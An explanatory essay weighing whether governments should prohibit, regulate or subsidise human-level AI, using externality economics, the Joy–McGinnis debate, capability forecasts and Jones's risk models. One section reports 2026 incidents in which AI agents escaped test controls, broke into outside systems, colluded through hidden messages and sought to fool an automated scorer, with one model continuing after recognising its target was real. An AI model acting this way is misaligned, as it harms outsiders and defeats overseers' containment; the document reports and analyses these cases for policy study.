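# Prohibit, regulate or subsidise: how governments can decide about human-level AI, compared with climate, biotechnology and nuclear technology

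## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. The law professor John McGinnis gave this definition in *Accelerating AI* (2010), using the older name "strong AI". Most forecasters today call it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Several companies are trying to build it. A government that expects them to succeed can forbid the work, leave it legal but constrain it, or pay for more of it. It can also combine these, for instance by banning some uses, taxing others and funding safety research. Governments have a part in the decision because much of the benefit and harm would reach people who neither build nor buy AI.

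Economists call such a gain or harm an *externality*, meaning an effect of an activity on people other than those who decide on it. For example, a paper mill that pollutes a river harms the fishermen downstream, and a beekeeper's bees benefit the neighbour whose orchard they pollinate.

- A *prohibition* is a legal ban on developing or using a technology, whether total, above a threshold or for listed uses. Many countries forbid builders to use asbestos. A *moratorium* is a prohibition meant to end at a date or when some condition holds, as when a government closes a fishery until the stock recovers.
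- *Regulation* means rules, taxes, liability or approval requirements that leave an activity legal but change how people do it. Carmakers may sell cars, but only with seat belts.
- A *corrective tax* is one form of regulation, a tax set equal to the harm an activity does to others. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. A charge on each tonne of landfill waste is an example if it matches the harm to the neighbours.
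- A *subsidy* is public money, tax relief or other public support that increases an activity. Governments that help households pay for insulation subsidise insulation.

These categories overlap. A high enough tax can stop an activity altogether, and a ban that applies only above a certain size leaves everyone below it free to carry on.

### Why markets get externalities wrong

People who decide how much of something to make compare their own costs with their own receipts, and an externality appears in neither. Take some competing paper mills on one river, with invented numbers. Buyers value the next tonne of paper at 100 − q dollars, where q is the number of tonnes the mills already make. A tonne costs the mills 20 dollars to produce, and the waste from it costs the fishermen another 30. The mills expand until the next tonne is worth only what it costs them:

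100 − q = 20, so q = 80.

Counting the fishermen's losses, they ought to stop earlier:

100 − q = 20 + 30, so q = 50.

Every tonne between the fiftieth and the eightieth costs more than it is worth, and the total loss is ½ × 30 × 30 = 450 dollars. A corrective tax of 30 dollars a tonne removes this loss, because the mills then face the full cost and stop at 50 tonnes without a quota.

When an activity benefits others, people do too little of it. Suppose a vaccine dose costs 50 dollars, is worth 40 dollars to a patient, and is worth 25 dollars to the people she would otherwise infect. She declines it, although it would do 65 dollars of good for 50. A 25-dollar subsidy lowers her price to 25 dollars, so she buys it. Research has the same problem, since a company that pays for a discovery can rarely charge everyone who uses it.

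When only two or three parties are affected, they can sometimes settle the problem by striking a bargain. For example, the fishermen might pay the mills to make less paper. Bargaining stops working when there are millions of parties, or when some of them aren't born yet.

An AI company collects subscription fees, but not the full value to patients of a drug that its model helps to find, and it doesn't bear the full loss when a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's computers. So the market may supply too much of some kinds of AI work and too little of others, which is one reason to doubt that any single policy towards "AI" could be right. The tax in the mill example works only because the government knows the figure of 30, and nobody has a comparable figure for human-level AI.

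### Joy's call to stop and McGinnis's answer

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for stopping in an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the design of materials atom by atom) could make humans an endangered species. Dixon reported at the time in *Manifest Technology* that Joy called for a broad public discussion of the risks and even of voluntary relinquishment, meaning that scientists would give up research in these fields.

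In a talk of October 1999 (*Technology and humanity reach crossroads*), which he later expanded into the essay, Joy observed that the weapons of the twentieth century often needed large industrial plants or rare expertise. He expected the powerful technologies of the next century to be small, portable and within reach of small groups, and therefore much harder to control. Critics answered quickly, including the futurist Max More, who called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

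McGinnis wrote the fullest reply ten years later, and he put the matter in the three-way form used here: prohibit, regulate or support. He first argues that human-level AI is plausible. Thinking, on his view, doesn't depend on the material that does it, computing hardware would probably match the brain between 2025 and 2030, and software was improving alongside. From there his argument runs roughly like this:

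1. Nobody can verify a ban on AI research.
2. A country that holds back hands a military advantage to hostile states.
3. Researchers can feasibly build AI that does not harm people.
4. Of all the fast-moving technologies, only AI helps society to judge the others.
5. Therefore the state should fund safe AI through peer-reviewed grants, and should not ban AI or regulate it heavily.

McGinnis supports his claim about verification by comparing AI with the atomic bomb. A bomb requires few technologies, and hardly any group other than a state has the infrastructure and money to build one. Even so, he thinks international institutions cannot verify a ban on making bombs, and he cites Iran and North Korea as states that nobody could persuade to give them up. He thinks a ban on AI would be even harder to verify, because there are many ways to develop it, colleges can afford the research, and a person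 can do it "in a garage". He doubts that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the resulting inventions pay so well.

Joy suggested that scientists swear something like a Hippocratic oath against dangerous AI research. McGinnis expects many to refuse because they don't share Joy's forecast, and governments and employers to tempt or press others into breaking the oath. Even scientists who wanted to keep it would struggle, since no one can tell in advance which discovery will move AI forward.

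Joy and McGinnis both think that small groups could do this work out of sight. Joy concludes that society should stop before the knowledge exists, but McGinnis concludes that it can't stop. Their shared premise is also dated. In 2010, McGinnis limited his claim to "current technology and current geopolitics". Companies now train the most capable models on enormous amounts of compute (processing power, and the chips that supply it), and people disagree about whether this makes a ban enforceable.

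The military premise depends on the premise about verification. McGinnis describes armed forces that already relied on computing. The United States, for example, had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. He argues that if the United States gave up AI alone, "rogue nations" would have more reason to pursue it, and that if it sought a treaty, nobody could check that the others were complying. But if inspectors could check, mutual restraint wouldn't have to favour anyone. McGinnis also assumes that the world is better off with the United States ahead, which many governments would dispute.

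His case for safe AI, which he calls "friendly AI", begins with evolution. Animals put their own welfare first because those that did so left more descendants. AI has no such ancestry, so he thinks people who expect it to seize power are projecting human nature onto a machine. He considers indifference to human welfare the likelier problem, and expects programmers to prevent it by building human values into the system's decisions. He allows that some AI might be hostile, for example if developers bred it through a tournament in which versions advanced by defeating other versions.

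That exception looks less remote now than it did in 2010. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics. This method strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. That is closer to selection than to writing values into a program by hand, although the models don't compete in a tournament. The reasoning also has a larger gap, because even if a machine need not want power, it doesn't follow that anybody knows how to make it care about people.

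McGinnis's most original premise is that AI differs from biotechnology or nanotechnology because it can help people assess them. He recalls that few people saw any risk of a warmer climate when energy-intensive machines first spread. Better analysis might have raised the alarm earlier, and it might also calm false fears that block useful inventions. Economists would call this benefit a positive externality, a standard reason for a subsidy, because everyone gains from sounder public decisions whether or not they paid for the AI. McGinnis adds the condition that the AI itself "remains beneficent", so this premise depends on whether safe AI is feasible.

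Recent evidence on AI models' judgement is mixed at best. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but weighing the consequences of a new technology probably depends more on this kind of judgement than on fast coding.

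McGinnis admits that the government couldn't write clear requirements for a friendly AI project, or even define the end product well enough to offer a prize for it. He proposes grants instead, on the model of the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects designed both to advance AI and to build in safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. A safe system with a head start might then help to contain less safe ones. This is an early version of what later writers call *differential technology development*, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. However, the grants would also speed up AI in general, and it is disputable whether governments should pay for that.

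The essay is weakest on regulation. Nearly all of its argument concerns bans and treaties. McGinnis objects that officials don't know enough to write good requirements, which counts against detailed technical rules but much less against making developers liable for the damage they cause, since liability doesn't require officials to know how to build a friendly AI. He would presumably reply that slowing American developers in any way helps their rivals.

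### AI capability in late 2026

AI systems now finish long tasks when a computer can check the result, but do less well at messier work. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evaluations on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives lower figures for the company's own agents, with an estimated success rate in October of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto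 freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate of 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Forecasts differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, whereas *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the expert panel LEAP gave 2050 as its median date for AGI.

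Part of that gap comes from different definitions. LEAP's AGI must outdo the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The superhuman researcher only has to be good enough that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. A looser definition requires AI to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. By that definition, 22.3% of 103 researchers told the outlet Cybernews in October that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), though an online poll that small is weak evidence.

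The remaining disagreement is about evidence. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are far tidier than real research, and that OpenAI's internal results grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But the slow forecasts have a poor recent record. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. LEAP's panel also answered in April and May, months before METR published its estimate for Anthropic.

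## Listing the gains and harms that fall on others

Whichever forecast of human-level AI proves right, a government has to know which effects it wants more or less of before it picks a policy. It can start by listing the effects and asking three questions about each.

Which policy would help depends partly on who gets the gain or bears the harm, whether people can undo it, and whether it grows with more capable models, more users or faster change. A customer can complain, switch or sue under a contract, while a bystander usually has fewer options. The law can require someone to pay for reversible damage after it happens, but only measures taken beforehand are useful against damage that people can't undo. A limit on the most capable models does little about a harm that comes from millions of people using ordinary ones, and a rule about users does little for workers who have two years to adjust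 to a change when they need ten.

For AI, the list looks roughly like this:

| Effect | Who gets or bears it | Can people undo it? | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that others reuse | Researchers, competitors, later generations | No, and they rarely want to | Capability, and the number of people who build on it |
| Value that users keep | Customers | Yes, by stopping | Number of users |
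| Accidents | Customers and bystanders | Often, at a cost | Number of users; capability, once systems act alone |
| Misuse | Victims of fraud, intrusion or attack | Sometimes; never a death | Capability and ease of access |
| Loss of human control | Possibly everyone | Perhaps never | Capability, and speed beyond what people can supervise |
| Job loss | Workers, their families and towns | Partly, if other work exists | Speed |
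| Concentrated power | Citizens, small firms, poorer countries | With difficulty | A lead in capability, and users who depend on it |

### Gains that developers don't collect

Other people can use a company's discovery without using it up. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2022 the company and the European Bioinformatics Institute put predictions for more than 200 million proteins online for free. A laboratory that studies a parasite can now look up a protein shape that it might otherwise have spent months measuring, and DeepMind earns nothing from this.

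Users also keep part of the value of what they buy. If someone pays 20 dollars a month for a model that saves her 100 dollars' worth of work, she keeps 80. That 80 dollars is an externality of the company's decision to build the model, because the company counts only her 20 dollars as a gain. It isn't an externality of her decision to subscribe, since she gets the benefit herself.

William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. He reached this figure by comparing the productivity growth of American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001 with the profits that innovation could explain. The rest of the value went to other people, mostly to consumers through lower prices.

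This is a strong reason to take the gains seriously, but the figure is an average over half a century of very different inventions. It also doesn't measure how much extra research a subsidy would produce. Companies already spend heavily on AI, and some of that spending goes on winning customers from one another, which earns the winner more than it adds for everyone else. Multiplying AI revenues by 44 is therefore not a sound way to estimate AI's benefit.

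The gains and harms may fall on different people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which about half the studies took a positive view of AI's effect on wellbeing and half a negative one. Studies were most positive about income, cognitive capabilities and health, and most negative about inequality, social relationships and employment. An average would hide these differences, which a government needs to know about.

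### Harms that developers don't pay for

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI companies spend too little on safety because they are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. He notes that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety.

One of Kolt's examples shows how accidents that are trivial individually can add up to serious harm. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer forum for programmers, found that ChatGPT's answers looked reliable but were often wrong. The forum couldn't check them as fast as people posted them, so it banned them all. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but people would also trust it more and check it less. Kolt worries most about systems that run critical infrastructure, where a single malfunction could do great damage.

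The amount of misuse depends on how many people can use a model to do harm, as well as on what the model can do. A model that only a trained chemist can use to commit a crime adds few potential criminals, while one that guides a beginner through every step may add many. Some harms are also harder to undo than others, since a bank can repay a fraud victim but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

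Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose aims they don't share. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions whether this would have to end in catastrophe. He grants that a superintelligence, an AI far abler than any person, would care nothing for human welfare and would want resources. In his model it wants zinc, which humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. It does best by stealing with impunity (S), less well by trading (E) and worst by stealing and suffering a penalty (−P):

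S > E > −P

As long as a government can credibly impose the penalty, the system trades. Thompson then takes away humanity's protections one at a time:

1. No government can punish the system, but it has rivals. People can flee to a rival, so it takes less in order to keep them.
2. People have nowhere to flee. A patient system still leaves them enough to go on producing, because ruining them would shrink what it can take later.
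3. The system has no lasting interest in people. They can refuse to produce more than they need to live, so it has to pay in advance for anything further.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system, they can't escape it, and it is short-sighted. This usefully corrects the idea that power and indifference are enough. But his argument depends on humans making something that the system wants and can't get more easily by itself. A system with its own robotic mines would have little use for human miners, and it might want their land. Even where his argument holds, people trapped under a single superintelligence live as its subjects, possibly for good, so loss of control still belongs among the harms that people may never undo.

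Job loss differs from the other effects because it mostly moves income from some people to others. If AI lets a law firm do with five clerks what used to take ten, five people lose their wages, but the firm or its clients save the same amount. Economists call this a *pecuniary* externality, meaning one that works through wages and prices. Society as a whole loses when people spend months out of work, when nobody will pay for their skills any more and when towns lose their main employer. Those losses depend heavily on how fast the jobs disappear, since many clerks would retire over twenty years anyway. According to O'Neill and colleagues, many economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as happened after the Industrial Revolution, whereas many AI researchers expect an AI that can do most cognitive work to cause mass unemployment. If the researchers are right, retraining won't help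 much, because there will be fewer jobs to retrain for.

Concentrated power makes the other harms harder to fix. It tends to weaken voters, courts and competitors, which are the usual means of undoing it. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value of AI, while poorer countries supply much of the precarious data work. They reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries (a position called post-growth) and blame the economic system more than the technology. They also expect AI misinformation to weaken public institutions, which would then supervise AI less well, and one can share that worry without blaming the economic system.

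### What AI agents did to outsiders in 2026

Some of this harm has already happened. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computers whose owners had no part in the companies' work.

The largest case began in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They had earlier taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and kept it as a base for later attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI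 Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the incident also involved accounts on four other public services.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given an unintentionally impossible task and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how that scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the attack didn't improve their scores at all, so it harmed outsiders without benefiting anyone. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information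 from the report, though METR says it flagged any important redaction.

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) describes an earlier intrusion into a government site. In mid-June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was refused some of the data it requested. It then got into an old portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health system, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The figures were aggregates, and the government believes that the agent reached no personal data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told the authorities on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws. OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government sites, including this one, and Australia now intends to make immediate reporting compulsory.

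*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs and found six in which its models entered the systems of three organisations in total. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
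- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model hadn't known about, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

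Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, whereas OpenAI calls its agents' actions misaligned. The distinction hardly matters to a company whose passwords have leaked, but it matters for this list because the two kinds of failure become more harmful for different reasons. An open connection does more damage as a company runs more tests through it. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a million runs at the same rate would produce about 43 such cases. Working around controls becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. More capable models may also behave better, since only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped on its own, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

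The damage so far looks modest and mostly reparable. People can replace credentials and rebuild servers, but they can't take back copied data. Some of the damage was only a nuisance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits, and that its moderators had to delete the pages.

More worrying, few victims knew what had happened to them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Services Australia, which ran the Medicare portal, heard about its incident nearly three months after it happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they come from companies that looked for incidents and published what they found. Anthropic also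 counts the damage in credentials, database rows and affected systems, whereas a corrective tax would need a figure in dollars.

### Why one technology can need a subsidy and a restriction

The gains and harms on the list come from different decisions, or what economists call different *margins*. A margin is a choice to do a little more or a little less of one particular thing. A government can encourage more of one thing while discouraging another.

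Suppose a research project would cost an AI company $10 million, earn it $6 million and, through its published results, give other people benefits worth $9 million. The company would turn the project down because it would lose $4 million, although society as a whole would gain $5 million (6 + 9 − 10).

The tests are worth $6 million to the company. Running them costs $1 million in an environment with a leaky internet connection, or $3 million in a sealed one. The company chooses the leaky environment because its net gain is $5 million there and would be only $3 million in the sealed one. But the leaky environment also creates a 1% chance of a $500 million loss to outsiders, which is an expected loss of $5 million. After subtracting that loss, the leaky tests have no net value to society, while the sealed tests would be worth $3 million.

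| Policy | Project | Tests | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the company alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban both activities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 5 towards each activity | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Require sealed tests | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pay 5 towards the project and require sealed tests | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The subsidy cancels out in the total because the company gains what taxpayers lose. People who argued only about whether to ban this company's work or leave it alone would be choosing between two options that each have a total of zero.

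Policymakers have an easier choice in this example because the company can do the research without the leaky tests. Suppose instead that the published results would also help criminals, causing an expected harm of 7, and that nobody can separate the useful part from the dangerous part. The project is then worth 5 − 7 = −2, and a government shouldn't pay for it. AI has many such cases, since a model that reasons better about medicines will often reason better about poisons. How far a government can combine subsidies with restrictions depends on how well developers can separate the benefits from the dangers, for instance by sealing a test environment, checking who gets access or leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

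### Effects through energy and biology

AI also changes the harm that other technologies do, most visibly through its use of electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3%. The burden is uneven. In the United States, the IEA expected data centres to account for nearly half of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030.

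AI can also save energy, for example by helping factories and power grids run more efficiently. The IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the energy sector's total, which is more than it expected data centres to emit. But it saw nothing under way that would ensure such adoption.

O'Neill and colleagues are more sceptical. They report that over 80% of studies describe AI's environmental effects as positive, but that most of those studies look at a single application and ignore AI's effects on the whole economy. Their main concern is the *rebound effect*, in which people respond to greater efficiency by consuming more. For example, if AI cuts the fuel a lorry needs per kilometre by 20%, but cheaper freight leads companies to send lorries 10% further, fuel use falls by only 12%, because 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. If they send lorries 25%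 further, the saving disappears. O'Neill and colleagues expect explosive economic growth to outweigh any gain in efficiency. This would require the growth to happen and to keep depending on energy and materials, and economists disagree widely about the growth.

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre does the same damage as a tonne from a steelworks. This harm belongs on the list, but it is mainly a reason to act on emissions, whoever causes them.

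In biology, the gains and harms are harder to separate. Kolt points out that people can repurpose drug discovery tools to design chemical weapons. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But the ability to design a working virus is also a cause for concern, and the developers of the underlying models had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. This restriction still allowed useful work on viruses that infect bacteria, but it lasts only until someone adds the missing data.

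*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI already helps amateurs with dangerous laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Only about four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded, so this comparison had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

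Those results are consistent with AI giving novices no help, but also with it more than doubling their chances. The participants used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, and the trial didn't include trained biologists, who might benefit more from the same advice. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about the recent past but little about a human-level system.

### Whether AI helps people govern other technologies

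AlphaFold speeds up biology, but it isn't evidence for or against McGinnis's claim that AI helps society to judge other technologies. That claim requires AI to improve decisions about which biology to allow.

AI models are approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with people on questions about future events. It used a version of the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the leading models had already overtaken the general public. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. A cheap forecaster of that quality would be useful to a ministry that can't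 afford a panel of experts for every decision.

However, the institute can score its questions fairly soon, while questions about technology policy often can't be scored so quickly. A government considering a ban wants to know what would happen with and without it, perhaps over thirty years, but it will observe only one of the two. The models also graded philosophical arguments poorly, which is a further reason for caution.

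AI has been more clearly useful in searching records that are too large for people to read. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. OpenAI used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, and found that forbidden communication between agents had become more common during a training run. However, METR describes its AI assistants as often unreliable, and OpenAI made its discovery after the damage had been done. Both were also investigating problems that AI had caused, so part of the benefit only offsets a harm that wouldn't otherwise have existed, and a list of gains should count only the net gain.

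AI can also make public judgement worse. O'Neill and colleagues list automated persuasion and the fragmentation of shared knowledge among its risks. Stack Overflow had a small version of the same problem when users posted many plausible but wrong AI-generated answers. A regulator with better forecasts may still have to persuade a public that distrusts much of what it reads.

McGinnis's premise holds up best where someone can check the answer afterwards, as with short-range forecasts or searches through transcripts. The evidence is still limited for the harder decision he wanted help with, which was whether to allow a technology whose effects will take decades to appear.

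## Weighing faster growth against a chance of catastrophe

Human extinction is the worst of the harms that people can't undo. A government has to decide beforehand what chance of extinction, if any, the gains from AI would justify. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, models when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the highest acceptable risk ranges from under 1% to over 90% depending on the assumptions, which therefore matter more than any single figure.

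### The risk that faster growth could justify

Jones compares a world without advanced AI to one that adopts it. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance, δ, that the technology kills everyone as soon as people start using it. A society that wants the highest expected welfare should adopt AI if

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

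U is the welfare of everyone alive now and later, with later years counting for less, and the dead count as zero. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

If the world without AI is worth 95% as much as the world where AI succeeds, society should accept any risk below 5%.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Economists call this the *curvature of utility*, and Jones measures it with a number, γ. When γ = 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When γ = 2, a person's welfare in a year is

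u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption relative to the American average today. An average American scores 6. Doubling her consumption raises this to 6.5 and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but no fortune gets her to 7. Jones chose the 7 so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, because American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

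With these numbers, anyone can check the cut-off by hand. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and a death rate of 1% makes that 2%:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- Highest acceptable risk: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

The 350 is what the future would be worth if everyone were already at the ceiling. AI can add to welfare only by closing the small gap that remains.

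| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In slides for his next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones rounds these results to 33% under log utility, 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and 25% if AI also halves the death rate. The 2% figure fits the working paper's cut-off at γ = 3, but the cut-off at γ = 2 is more than twice as high.

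The 33% comes from a simpler version in which society can stop using AI at any time. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under log utility this takes 40 years. If people survive, they end up 55 times as rich, but the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. With γ = 2 they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, so society should never begin using AI, even under log utility. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%.

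Longer lives raise the cut-off so much because someone who already lives comfortably gains little from buying more, but a lot from another fifty healthy years. Jones assumes that AI could cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad for the individual, so a large cut in the risk of death from cancer can make up for a sizeable risk of death from AI.

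That argument holds only if the medical gains require the dangerous technology. Jones's slides list focusing on narrower AI, such as AI for medical research, as one possible way to reduce the risk. If narrower systems could deliver most of the medical gains, governments should compare human-level AI with a world that already has those gains, and the 25% would fall back towards 2%.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the cut-offs. Even people who accepted the model would disagree about how much risk to accept, because the poor gain more from extra consumption and so would accept more risk than the rich. The companies taking the risk, however, are in rich countries.

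### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Economists get such figures from small risks. For example, if 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they want $10 million for one expected death. The sum for AI is then:

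- $10 million × 1% risk = $100,000 per person
- $100,000 over 20 years = $5,000 a year
- $5,000 out of GDP per person of $85,000 = 5.9%, or roughly 5% of GDP a year

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At the same ratio of GDP given up to risk of death, a 1% risk would justify giving up only about 13% of one year's GDP, or $11,000 per person. Jones cautions that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the right amount.

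The $100,000 figure also assumes that the payment would remove the whole risk, which isn't possible. Jones's main model therefore assumes that half of the 1% risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, which brings the risk down to 0.75%. The optimal spending in this model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about a future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

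These results are hard to reconcile with his own value of $10 million per life. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person, so people shouldn't spend the money at all. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which appears to explain the discrepancy. The 15.8% and the 8.1% are therefore probably much too high for a risk of 1%.

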